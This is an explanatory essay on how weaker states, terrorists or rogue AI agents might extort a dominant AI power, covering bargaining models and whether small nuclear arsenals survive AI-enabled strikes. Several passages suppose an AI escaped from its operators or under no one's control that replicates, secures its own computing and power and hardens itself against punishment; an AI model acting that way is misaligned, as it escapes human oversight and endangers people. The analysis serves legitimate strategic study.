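# Extortion of a dominant AI power by weaker actors able to cause catastrophic damage

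## A dominant AI power and the actors who could still threaten it

A dominant AI power is a state, coalition or AI system that holds far more AI-derived power than everyone else. It could still face extortion from weaker actors that kept the means to do it catastrophic harm. In the simplest case, one country has AI systems that design its weapons, manage much of its industry and guard its networks, all far better than anything its rivals can build. Another country is small and poor but has a few dozen nuclear warheads. The small country demands 100,000 advanced AI chips by the end of the month and threatens to launch its missiles at the larger country's biggest cities if it doesn't get them. It would lose the war and probably cease to exist, but it might destroy several cities first, and the larger country can't be certain of stopping every missile.

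Whether the larger country should give in depends partly on engineering (how many warheads would get through) and partly on strategy (whether the threat is a bluff, and who else is watching to see if it works). A terrorist group with an engineered pathogen, or an AI system that has escaped its operators, could make much the same demand. A world with one dominant power and some weaker actors who can still do it catastrophic harm is near-unipolar. The problem also bears on research priorities, because some AI safety researchers study bargaining and conflict between AI systems, and it isn't obvious that their work would be useful once one power was far ahead of the rest.

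### Short of a singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) uses the term "singleton" for full dominance, meaning a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers include preventing any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could qualify. A singleton may contain any number of people and groups with their own goals, as long as there is no other independent agency at the highest level. For Bostrom, a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

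By that standard, the small nuclear country is enough to rule out a singleton. Its government takes orders from no one, and the dominant power can't tax it or redraw its borders without risking a launch. But Bostrom's definition refers to threats to existence and supremacy, and a dominant power could lose three cities without coming close to losing either. A power might therefore meet the definition and still have reason to fear a cult with a pathogen. Extortion only requires the ability to do harm that the dominant power would make concessions to avoid, which is much easier than threatening its rule.

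A related term, decisive strategic advantage, comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and means a lead large enough to let an actor achieve complete world domination. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a wiki entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, notes that domination may be much harder to achieve than the ability to threaten destruction, and may require that no existing or future attack could succeed. In a near-unipolar world, the dominant power has not achieved complete domination, and some weaker actors can still threaten destruction.

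Later writers have tried to make the term easier to apply. The blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, defines it as the unilateral ability, plus the plausible political will, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own. Taken alone, that definition would let a power freeze its rivals' research and leave their old warheads sitting in the silos. So pimpale adds a requirement about second-strike capability, meaning the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. The dominant power must break it somewhere: the victim's leaders can't or won't give the order, or the weapons can't launch, or missile defences and shelters take the sting out of them. If none of this holds, the prospect of retaliation deters the dominant power much as it deters any other attacker. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating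 Restraint*, take a similar line. A decisive advantage, they write, requires bringing the expected harm from retaliation below an unacceptably disastrous level, and they think it "not at all clear" that this will be possible. (How small arsenals would fare against a defender with far better AI is a technical question of its own.)

The closest existing label for the near-unipolar case is "subnuclear dominance", from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). A state with subnuclear dominance can project power widely and subdue adversaries, but nuclear deterrence still holds. The paper distinguishes this from a "strategic monopoly", in which the nuclear balance is gone and rivals are at the mercy of the dominant state. The near-unipolar case is broader than subnuclear dominance because the remaining threat might be a virus or a cyberattack, and the actor behind it need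 not be a state.

### Who holds the power, and who can hurt it

The dominant power could be a human-led state or coalition that uses AI as a tool. Such a power has a population that an enemy can kill and leaders who must answer to voters, or at least to generals. It could also be an AI under human control, where the system does most of the planning and monitoring but a group of people, perhaps a government or a company's executives, can still overrule it. Or it could be an AI under no one's control, which holds the power itself and pursues whatever goals it has.

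An extorter needs to know which of these it is facing. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that exploiting a capacity for hurting requires knowing what an adversary treasures and what scares him. A threat to burn cities works on a government that cares about the people in them. An AI that no one controls might care only about its datacentres and power supply, or about something an outsider would not guess.

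The kinds of dominant power also differ in how they would be willing to respond. As pimpale points out, a bioweapon that kills 99% of humanity and spares a chosen few might be acceptable to a terrorist group but isn't an option for a democracy. An AI might have fewer scruples than a government, or be less cautious. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom contends that many of the factors that keep humans from exploiting a decisive advantage don't apply to artificial systems. People are reluctant, for instance, to bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. This is a claim about what such systems could be like, but an AI that people trained and still direct might well share human caution.

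Outsiders may struggle to tell the kinds apart. Patell and Guest cite work on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. The researchers consistently linked the company's capabilities to US state power. A weaker actor could make the same connection and threaten a government that doesn't control the system.

The weaker actors are just as varied. Terrorist groups and small pariah states behave differently enough in a standoff to be treated separately, though Hendrycks and colleagues group them as "rogue actors", which makes sense when the aim is to keep dangerous technology away from both. A state has territory, a population and leaders who can be located. It can receive a shipment of chips, and it can still lose everything to retaliation afterwards. A terrorist group may have no territory to lose, and its members may be willing to die.

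The third kind of actor is a small group or single person using an open-weight model, which anyone with the hardware can run and alter because its parameters are public. The dominant power may never have heard of these actors before they make a demand. The fourth is a rogue AI agent, which acts outside the control of any person or institution. It has no population to punish, and it's unclear what it would accept as payment.

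### Threats and the default

Extortion means threatening to make a target worse off than it would otherwise be unless it hands something over. Almost all the difficulty with this definition is in establishing how well off the target would otherwise be. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion has the same basic structure as haggling over a price, in that both sides prefer a deal to the worst outcome and argue over its terms. The two differ in how the outcomes compare with a "default option", which is what would have happened anyway.

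The essay *extortion and trade negotiations* lays the moves out in order. The extorter can leave things alone, which produces the default, or it can make a threat. The target then surrenders or resists. If the target resists, the extorter either carries out the threat or backs off. The sequence is extortion if:

- the extorter likes surrender better than any other outcome;
- surrender leaves the target worse off than the default;
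- carrying out the threat leaves the extorter worse off than backing off would, and worse off than the default;
- a carried-out threat leaves the target worse off than the default.

The small country's demand for chips is clearly extortion, because it threatens to leave the larger country worse off than the default, in which the chips stay where they are and nobody launches anything. If the small country had instead offered uranium for the chips and walked away when refused, that would have been trade, because the larger country would have ended up where it started.

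Whether a threat is extortion doesn't depend on whether it is meant to deter or compel. Deterrence uses a threat to stop someone from acting, while compellence uses one to make them act or give something up. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* distinguishes the two by timing and by who has to move first. I can deter you from driving forward by parking my car in front of yours, which leaves the decision to collide to you. To compel me to move, you have to drive at me so fast that only I can prevent the crash, which is harder to arrange. Someone making a compellent threat has to set a deadline and say how much they want, and often nobody believes the threat until they have started to carry it out.

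A threat also needs an assurance that a party which complies won't suffer anyway. "One more step and I shoot" is useless unless the other person believes that stopping will save him. The small country has to convince its target that it won't make another demand after it receives 100,000 chips. Schelling remarks that ordinary blackmailers have this problem too.

Most extortion is compellence, since the extorter wants something handed over. But if the small country threatens to launch if the dominant power builds missile defences, the threat is deterrence in form, because it only requires the dominant power to refrain. The dominant power still gives up something it was free to have. According to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, deterring every challenge to the status quo in effect compels others to accept it, and a challenger who does badly under the status quo may see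 the threat as a provocation.

Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on the default it is compared with, and people often disagree about the default. In *Coercion*, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener retells a well-known example from Robert Nozick. A slave owner beats his slave every morning. One day he says that he will skip the next day's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer if the baseline is what normally happens (a statistical baseline), because the slave can end up better off than usual. It is a threat if the baseline is what ought to happen (a moral baseline), because nobody should beat him or own him. Nozick's answer was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, and critics objected that this puts too much weight on the recipient's feelings.

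States also disagree about what counts as the default. *extortion and trade negotiations* describes the Cuban missile crisis this way: the Americans took the default to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets took it to be that a country may station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. Negotiators also try to move the default on purpose. One who says "My president is crazy, so give me something to calm him down" is presenting a threat as something outside his control. Similarly, a small nuclear state could say that its generals control the warheads and that it can't answer for them if sanctions continue.

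### An order to disarm

Now suppose the small country has demanded nothing, but the dominant power worries that it might one day. The dominant power orders it to give up its warheads within sixty days or face a strike to destroy them. This is preventive disarmament, which means removing another actor's means of harm, by force or pressure, before it has threatened to use them. The small country answers that if it is struck, it will launch every surviving warhead at the dominant power's cities.

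If the default is that each side leaves the other alone, the small country's threat is not extortion, because backing down leaves the dominant power exactly where the default would have. If the default is that the disarmament goes ahead, the same threat is extortion, because all four conditions hold. Backing down leaves the dominant power worse off than the default, a launch leaves it far worse off, and the small country would rather lose its warheads than launch them and die.

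The choice of default also affects whether the order to disarm is extortion. If the default is mutual non-interference, the order is extortion as long as a strike would leave the dominant power worse off than leaving the warheads alone. If the dominant power could destroy them at no risk and would like to, it loses nothing by carrying out the threat, and the order is closer to an announcement of what it intends to do anyway.

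None of the standard ways to pick a default gives a clear answer here. *Factors of extortion scenarios* tentatively defines the default as what each party would have done if it were just maximising its own utility. A dominant power left to its own interests might well disarm everyone, so this default favours whoever could otherwise act with impunity. A statistical baseline, meaning what normally happens, favours the small country today, because countries with nuclear weapons usually keep them. But if a dominant power had already disarmed six countries, that would have changed what is normal, and the seventh country's threat to retaliate would look like an attempt to make things worse than usual, which is uncomfortably close to the slave owner's position.

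The two governments will disagree about what a moral baseline permits. The dominant power will say that nobody has a right to hold foreign cities hostage, and its case is stronger if the small country once signed a treaty renouncing nuclear weapons. The small country will say that it is defending itself, and it has reason to be afraid. Patell and Guest call a state's use of a decisive advantage to undermine another country's survival "trampling". They explain that a promise not to trample is hard to believe because officials leave, and the intentions of those who stay may change once overwhelming power is in reach. The dominant power also cannot easily show that the warheads are all it wants, and it loses much of its reason to keep its word once they are gone.

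The dominant power also has reason to worry, because weapons that deter a strike can later back a demand for chips. *Factors of extortion scenarios* concedes that building up counterthreats may be indistinguishable from preparing to make threats.

Outsiders would split as well. The same essay suggests that people condemn extortion because it leaves most of them worse off, and tolerate retaliation because it can keep others cooperative. By that test, outsiders' views would depend largely on how the dominant power treats countries that have already disarmed. If it leaves them in peace, most of the world gains little from the small country's arsenal and bears the risk of a nuclear war. If it mistreats them, other small states will want the arsenal to remain.

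Some philosophers would call both governments coercive and leave the question of right and wrong for later. On the non-moralised views that Kiener describes, a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces just as a robber does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, the political philosopher Alan Wertheimer held that several baselines are useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue. That seems right here, because assigning blame requires a moral baseline, whereas predicting whether the missiles will be launched requires knowing which default each government believes in, and they may believe in different ones.

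The mismatch could start a war by itself. Suppose the dominant power has adopted a refusal commitment, a binding policy of never yielding to extortion, and has built it into the AI system that runs its defences. If that system treats disarmament as the default, it will classify the small country's answer as extortion, disregard it and strike. The small country sees its answer as deterrence and may have bound itself to launch. A refusal commitment therefore has to specify a default, and the other side has to know what it is. *extortion and trade negotiations* adds that picking some default matters more than picking exactly the right one, because the parties can adjust to a default once they know it.

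## When extortion pays for the weaker side

Even if both governments agree on the default, the small country's threat may not be worth making. In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Tobias Baumann tries to work out when threats are attractive. In his example, Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500, and she says she will press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

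Baumann describes their situation with three ratios:

- **Gain to loss.** Alice gains $1,000 if Bob pays and loses $500 if she has to press the button, so the ratio is 2.
- **Yielding to refusing.** Paying costs Bob $1,000. If he refuses and Alice presses the button, he loses a further $9,000, so the ratio is 0.11.
- **Harm to cost.** The button does $10,000 of harm to Bob and costs Alice $500, so the ratio is 20.

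As a rule of thumb, he expects extortion to work well only if the ratio of gain to loss is above 1, yielding to refusing is below 1, and harm to cost is above 1. He thinks one unfavourable ratio is enough to spoil it. During the Cold War, for example, neither superpower could sensibly say "give us money or we drop a nuclear bomb on you". The bomb would have hurt the target far more than paying, but the threatening side had too much to lose from retaliation.

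That reply is a counterthreat. To work out its effect, *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives Bob a button too, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If Bob is certain to press it whenever Alice presses hers, the result is the same as if Alice's button cost her $2,500 and Bob $11,000 (assuming he can go into debt).

| | Alice's button only | With Bob's counterthreat |
|---|---|---|
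| Gain to loss | 1,000 / 500 = 2 | 1,000 / 2,500 = 0.4 |
| Yielding to refusing | 1,000 / 9,000 = 0.11 | 1,000 / 10,000 = 0.10 |
| Harm to cost | 10,000 / 500 = 20 | 11,000 / 2,500 = 4.4 |

Alice now stands to lose more than she could gain, so by Baumann's test the threat no longer works. But Bob's button doesn't protect him if he refuses and Alice presses hers anyway, and she could also ask for more. When only Alice has a button, any demand between $500 and $5,000 passes all three of Baumann's tests. Bob's button changes the range to between $2,500 and $5,500, which excludes her original demand but would allow one for $3,000.

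The harm-to-cost ratio depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Utility has no natural unit, so we can just as well measure Alice's in units a tenth of the size. Her loss then becomes ten times as large a number and the ratio drops from 20 to 2, although nothing about the situation has changed. The other two ratios avoid this problem because each compares outcomes for the same person, so the units cancel. Schelling (1980) makes the same point about his own formulas in a footnote to *The Strategy of Conflict*. The harm-to-cost ratio therefore needs a common unit such as money, and even then a dollar may matter much more to Alice than to Bob.

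Little depends on this ratio. When the concession is a plain transfer of money, the other two ratios determine it (here, 2 × (1 + 9) = 20), and it is always above 1 if they favour the extorter.

### Adding uncertainty

Bob may doubt that Alice would really press the button, since it would cost her $500. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture from 1959, treats this sort of implausibility as built into most threats. So the target has to weigh the demand against a harm that may never arrive. It does better to pay if

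D + R < qH

where D is the size of the demand, R is the cost of inviting further threats, q is the chance that the extorter carries out a refused threat, and H is the harm if it does.

Suppose the demand is 100, the harm is 10,000 (both in billions of dollars, say) and the chance of a launch is 5%. Refusing has an expected cost of 500. Paying costs 100 plus R, so it is the better choice as long as R is below 400, which means that the target expects its payment to bring on fewer than four further demands of the same size. If the chance of a launch were 50%, the target could put up with almost 49. The answer is very sensitive to q, which is probably the number the target knows least about. (How an extorter can raise it is a separate problem.)

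Rearranging the same condition gives the lowest q at which paying makes sense, (D + R) / H, which is 1% if paying brings no further demands and 5% if it brings four. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) called this kind of threshold a "critical risk". He applied it to the Soviet decision about a nuclear first strike, where the critical risk was the probability of an American attack at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between striking and waiting.

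R should include only the demands that refusing would have prevented, since some extorters will make demands whatever the target does. R is also likely to be larger for some concessions than for others. In *Militarized Compellent Threats*, Sechser reports the political scientist Barry Posen's argument that yielding to a compellent threat invites future predation, while yielding to a deterrent one doesn't. Some concessions also make the next threat worse. For example, 100,000 advanced chips might help the small country design better missiles or hide the ones it has.

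H should include only harm that paying would prevent. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017) gives the example of a victim who values her files at $1,000 but may be willing to pay nothing because she has no confidence that the criminals will return them. In the nuclear case, suppose that a 2% chance of launch would remain after payment because missiles on alert can be launched by accident. Paying then lowers the chance of launch only from 5% to 2%. That reduction is worth 300, so paying is worthwhile only if fewer than two further demands follow.

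The extorter has its own sum to do. Making the threat is worthwhile if

pD > (1 − p)qC + K

where p is the chance that the target pays, C is what carrying out the threat would cost the extorter, and K is the punishment it can expect just for having made the threat. Without R and K, these two inequalities are equivalent to the conditions Schelling derived for a game in which one player threatens a punishment that would hurt both.

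Suppose the small country demands something it values at 100, values everything it would lose in a war at 1,000, thinks the target is as likely to pay as not, and expects no punishment for asking. Its expected gain is 50. Its expected loss is 25, because there is a one-in-forty chance that the target refuses and the country then launches. Making the threat is therefore rational, even though carrying it out would be ruinous, because the country is unlikely to have to do so. Baumann's rule of thumb seems too strict here. The gain-to-loss ratio is only 0.1, but that ratio compares the possible gain with the full loss from carrying out the threat and ignores how likely each is.

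The extorter also doesn't want to be too likely to launch. On these numbers, the threat isn't worth making if q is above 10%, and it won't make the target give in if q is below 1%. Schelling explains the asymmetry by comparing threats with promises, since a promise has to be carried out when it succeeds and a threat when it fails. Someone who has only a grenade but would prefer the milder threat of tear gas can threaten a small chance of setting the grenade off. A bluffer does better still because its real q is zero, as long as the target believes q is higher.

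C can also be a gain, because extorters sometimes benefit from carrying out their threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that a mafia may gain respect by following through, although it expects doing so to hurt the threatener's reputation in most cases. *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* (2023) studies a clearer example, in which attackers take control of accounts that help to run the Ethereum blockchain. They can trigger a penalty that destroys part of the owner's deposit, and they may collect a whistleblower's reward for doing it, which would make their threat easy to believe.

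### When one side has almost everything

An extreme gap in wealth changes most of these numbers. A demand of 100 is only 0.1% of the yearly income of a power that earns 100,000, but it could transform the country that receives it. The transfer is therefore worth much more to the extorter than it costs the target, which makes threats more tempting and payment easier. But the target's wealth doesn't appear in its inequality. The target should compare the demand with the expected harm, and being rich probably raises R, because every other weaker actor can see that the target has plenty left to demand.

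The dominant power's main advantage is in K. In the example above, the extorter gained 25, so an expected punishment worth more than 25 to it would have deterred it. One worth more than D is always enough, whatever the other values. A power that controls most of the world's trade, finance and computing could impose far more than that on a small state, perhaps without using military force. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests a policy of punishing threats even when the threatener doesn't follow through, and Baumann credits criminal law, which does this, with making extortion fairly rare.

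However, K is an expected punishment, and it depends on finding the extorter and on the extorter having something to take. Consider a terrorist group that values all it has, including its members' lives, at 200. If it has a 5% chance of being caught, the most that K can be is 10. Its cost of carrying out the threat is also at most 200, which adds an expected loss of 5. Against an expected gain of 50, the threat is clearly worth making. To deter the group the dominant power would have to threaten it with a loss of more than 900, and the group doesn't have 900 to lose. Having little to lose makes an extorter cheap to run and hard to punish at the same time. (Collecting the payment may give the group away, of course, so a 5% chance could be optimistic on its part.)

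An uncontrolled AI system might be even harder to punish. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that sanctions, legal liability and even military force may not work against a system that can replicate and has secured its own computing or energy supply. That seems right for a system with copies in many places, but one that depends on a few datacentres still has those to lose.

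A small nuclear state has plenty to lose and is easy to locate, but punishing it for making a threat might provoke the launch that the dominant power wanted to avoid. The dominant power would have to choose penalties that hurt without looking like the start of a war, which limits K in the case where it would otherwise be largest.

A large K can also have a drawback. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that when threats are costly to make, threateners may raise their demands to compensate. If the small country faces a flat penalty of 40 for any threat, and the target is as likely to accept a demand for 200 as one for 100, the smaller demand is no longer worthwhile (50 against 65) but the larger one is (100 against 65). Penalties that grow with the size of the demand would avoid this.

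A dominant coalition is also vulnerable because an extorter could approach its members one at a time. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers what happens if Alice's button takes $1,000 from each of ten people instead of $10,000 from Bob. She can threaten each of them with impunity unless they act together, in which case she has less to gain from each person but just as much to fear from the group.

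### How much to ask for

So far the size of the demand has been fixed, but the extorter chooses it. The political scientist Todd Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* studies that choice with a simple model of one state coercing another. If the coercer knows exactly what the target is willing to bear, it demands the most the target will accept, the target accepts, and there is no war. That amount depends on the coercer's chance of winning a war plus what fighting would cost the target. A weaker actor has practically no chance of winning against a dominant power, so it can bargain only with the cost it can inflict. In the running example, it could ask for almost 500, less whatever the target loses by inviting further threats.

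In practice the extorter has to guess how much its target would pay. Suppose a target with good shelters would pay at most 200 and one without them up to 500, and the extorter can't tell which it faces. Either would pay 200, but the one with shelters would refuse to pay 500. If carrying out the threat would cost the extorter 1,000, and there is a 5% chance it would do so after a refusal, demanding 500 is the better bet when the chance that the target has good shelters is below about 55%. If carrying out the threat would cost 20,000, that threshold falls to 20%.

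Sechser makes the surprising claim that militarily powerful coercers should fail more often, because they lose little by going to war and so gamble on larger demands. A terrorist group isn't powerful, but it may also have little to lose from war, and it might gamble in much the same way. Sechser warns that his assumptions may fit terrorist groups poorly, since his model settles disputes with a winner-take-all war that such groups have no hope of winning. His model also implies that coercion succeeds more often against targets with a reputation for toughness, because coercers ask them for less.

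His main historical case is Stalin's pressure on Finland in 1939. Soviet negotiators wanted bases and territory to protect Leningrad, and they tried to find the Finns' limit by pointing to an island on a map and asking whether they might give it up. The Finns recognized the tactic and refused to cooperate. Stalin expected an easy invasion and barely reduced his demands. The war that followed killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, and Finland ceded more than he had originally asked for. Because Stalin was the stronger party, the case is a better example of misjudgment than of extortion by the weak.

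The prospect of a second demand also lowers the most a target should accept. A target that pays 500 shows the extorter that it can demand 500 again, while one that refuses looks tough and faces only the safe demand of 200 next time. If the second round is worth half as much as the first because it may never happen, refusing saves an expected 150, and the target's limit in the first round drops from 500 to 350. Sechser's model therefore gives one way to estimate R. It also suggests that R could be close to zero for small demands, because a tough target would have paid those too and the extorter learns nothing from the payment.

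That last result may not hold in a near-unipolar world. Sechser's model has only one coercer, but every group that might acquire a pathogen or a missile would be watching a dominant power. They could learn from even a small payment that such threats work. *Goliath's Curse*, in which Sechser deals with threats by strong states, argues that challengers can compensate a target for the reputation it loses by yielding if they ask for less or offer a side payment. A small country might likewise offer some uranium along with its demand for chips, so that the dominant power could call the deal a trade.

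### What the target cares about

H is the harm as the target sees it, so a threat to cities has an H of zero for an uncontrolled AI that is indifferent to people, unless the AI needs their residents to keep its machines running. But almost any goal would require computing hardware and electricity, so an extorter that could destroy the few plants making the AI's chips, or enough of its power stations, would have leverage over it.

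If a government relies on AI, a weaker actor can threaten its datacentres as well as its cities. Losing the datacentres that run its defences could leave the government more vulnerable to the next threat.

Weaker states have already begun to threaten this kind of target. In April 2026, during its war with Israel and the United States, Iran released a video threatening the Stargate AI data centre in Abu Dhabi, a $30 billion project linked to OpenAI. According to Republic World's *'Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google'*, an Iranian general said that power plants and technology firms across the region could also be targets if anyone attacked Iran's infrastructure. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported in September that Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain were still offline, months after Iran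 hit them. Iran threatened AI facilities in the Gulf again in October, according to Republika's *Iran Ancam Hancurkan Pusat Data dan Fasilitas AI di Teluk* (2026). The April threat was meant to deter attacks on Iran, but Iran could have used the same drones to back a demand.

An AI that expected such threats could spread out its hardware, keep spare capacity and bury its power supply. Each of these steps lowers H, and doing all three thoroughly might make the AI very hard to extort. Until then, outsiders could identify its dependence on a few sites as a weakness without knowing its goals.

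A target can also try to own things that an extorter has no use for. In Baumann's example, if Bob had a PhD instead of money, Alice could threaten to annul it but would gain nothing, because Bob couldn't give it to her. A dominant power might get some of the same protection from chips that run only in places it approves. Such chips would help less against an extorter that wanted a policy change, such as an end to sanctions.

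Baumann also suggests that the target hide or misrepresent its values, so that an extorter can't find the threat that would hurt most. The Ethereum model gives this some support, since its attackers can charge the highest ransom the victim would pay because they can predict the victim's losses well. But in Sechser's model, a coercer that knows its target's limit never demands more than that, and the target refuses only when the coercer has to guess. A dominant power that hid its values might therefore face weaker threats and smaller demands, but be more likely to see a threat carried out because an extorter misjudged its limit.

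## Whether small nuclear arsenals survive a defender with far better AI

The strength of a small country's nuclear threat depends on its second-strike capability, meaning how many of its warheads would survive an attack by the dominant power, receive a launch order and reach a target. That may be far fewer than the country owns. If the dominant power could destroy the country's missiles on the ground or shoot down any that took off, it could ignore the demand for chips.

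In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the former White House technology official Nikita Lalwani describe three ways to defeat a second strike. The dominant power could destroy all the weapons before they launch, which strategists call a "splendid first strike", cut the communications that carry the order to retaliate, or intercept the missiles in flight. It could also combine these, using a cyberattack to delay the launch while it hunts for launchers, and intercepting missiles from any it misses.

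Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI will make a disarming strike work against a major power, though they think very fast progress could change that. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), the blogger Govind Pimpale argues instead that such a strike has always been physically possible but too expensive, and that AI could bring the cost down by the mid-2030s.

### Finding submarines and launchers

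Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other. The ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, radar barely penetrates seawater, and the little noise a submarine makes is hard to separate from background noise on sonar.

Pimpale would start by searching for submarines with satellites. Synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and through cloud, can detect a moving submarine's wake in some conditions. In clear weather, satellites with lasers might detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface. Both methods detect submarines only intermittently, so underwater drones would have to follow each one after a satellite found it. AI could help to design and steer the drones, and to combine faint signals from satellites, sonar and magnetic sensors.

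But today's drones have little endurance and can't communicate far without being detected. A country can also protect its submarines by jamming an attacker's sensors, playing recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers, or keeping the submarines near home behind its own sensors. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who thinks ballistic missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least another twenty years. Winter-Levy adds that a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one would gain very little.

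Mobile launchers, which are large trucks carrying missiles, seem easier for AI to find. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and armies show their launchers in parades, which provides pictures for training a recognition system. Even a rough location would help, because in most published models of an attack on mobile launchers, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, and a smaller area takes fewer warheads.

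The countermeasures are cheap and don't require good AI. A country can hang netting over its roads, build dummy launchers, use tunnels, or drive its launchers faster to enlarge the area an attacker has to cover. An article from the Modern War Institute adds that AI could also help the hiding side, for instance by inserting fake images into a satellite feed or steering drones that imitate a submarine. Pimpale replies that a country with much better AI will overcome each countermeasure faster than its rival can invent the next. That seems more convincing for decoys, which better sensors might identify, than for tunnels, which may leave sensors nothing to detect.

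### Cutting the command links

Attacking a command system is the most direct use for better AI because much of the work is software. Pimpale's longer *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* lists the steps needed to launch on warning, from detecting the attack to sending out the codes, and notes that a long enough delay at any step would leave missiles in their silos when the attack arrived. Missiles fired from a submarine close to the coast could land within ten minutes, but Pimpale thinks leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the attack and order a response.

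But a delay alone doesn't disarm anyone. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that nuclear weapons are fairly primitive devices with no network connection, so nobody can hack them directly. The systems that transmit launch orders are more exposed, but an attacker can't test malware on the real network without seeming to start a war.

Some states have also arranged to retaliate without fresh orders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that commanders are to open if they conclude an attack has destroyed the country. North Korea stated in 2022 that if an attack endangered its nuclear command system, a strike would follow "automatically and immediately". It may have been exaggerating, but a dominant power planning to kill North Korea's leaders first would have to take the threat seriously. Such arrangements also raise the risk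 of an accidental launch, which giving in to extortion wouldn't remove.

### The price of an interceptor

Missile defence has to hit a warhead moving at about twenty times the speed of sound, usually within half an hour of launch, and tell it apart from decoys that cost much less than an interceptor. The United States has 44 interceptors for this purpose, and Pimpale estimates that each is 55% accurate. Lalwani expects them to stop a single missile but not a barrage.

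Pimpale frames the problem as a cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends on an extra weapon with what the other must spend to neutralise it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, every dollar spent on missiles forces the defender to spend ten. If AI-assisted engineering cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's stayed the same, the defender would need to spend only ten cents for every dollar spent on missiles. Adding missiles would then be a losing strategy for the country that relies on them.

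These prices are illustrative, and the drop from $10 million to $100,000 is hundredfold. Pimpale forecasts more generally that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million and make the two sides' costs equal. In the accounts of two rocket companies he examines, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, the companies' costs would fall by only a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require large savings in production and components, which Pimpale expects. He gives the example of star trackers, which satellites use to determine their orientation. They can cost over $100,000, although their parts may be worth only a few thousand.

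Assuming one interceptor per missile is also optimistic. Interceptors in orbit can hit a rocket while it is climbing, before it releases any decoys, but most of them are over the wrong part of the planet at any moment. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay otherwise fairly confident about AI's military potential, the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. Even at $100,000 each, the interceptors needed to stop a $1 million missile would cost more than $160 million.

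A dominant power facing a small country might not care about the cost-exchange ratio between its interceptors and the missiles they stop. Pimpale imagines a constellation of about 100,000 space-based interceptors. If the number required rises in proportion to the number of missiles, that would be enough to stop about 60 Hwasong-18s launched together from the same area. Excluding launch and replacement, the constellation would cost $1 trillion at $10 million per interceptor, or $10 billion at $100,000 per interceptor. The cost-exchange ratio decides who wins an arms race between countries of similar wealth. When one side is hundreds of times richer and the other is short of plutonium, the total cost matters more, and AI could plausibly make it affordable.

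The bigger problem may be that a country could smuggle a warhead into a port or send it in on an underwater drone, which interceptors couldn't stop. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a weak state could even threaten to cause a nuclear winter by detonating a hidden stockpile on its own territory. That would take a large number of weapons, probably more than a small country has.

### An arsenal of sixty warheads

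Most of this debate is about Russia, China and the United States. Pimpale largely leaves out smaller nuclear states for lack of space, and says the tactics against them would be much the same. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that these states would be significantly easier to disarm, because they have fewer warheads and fewer ways to deliver them.

North Korea is the obvious test case. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that it had assembled about 60 warheads by January 2026 and had enough material for at least 90. *South Korea estimates North Korea has up to 120 nuclear warheads* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported in August that South Korea's defence minister had given a range of 80 to 120, drawn from private research, a day after President Trump put the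 number at 57. This disagreement itself offers some protection, because an attacker that has found 60 warheads can't be sure it has found them all if there may be 120.

Some of the arguments that nuclear arsenals would survive are weaker for small ones. North Korea's whole arsenal would fill less than a third of one of the submarines Winter-Levy has in mind, so it can't rely on a single boat escaping with enough to destroy a country. Its territory is less than 1% the size of Russia's, which leaves a defender fewer roads to watch, and most of it is close to the sea. North Korea also has no prospect of matching the dominant power's AI.

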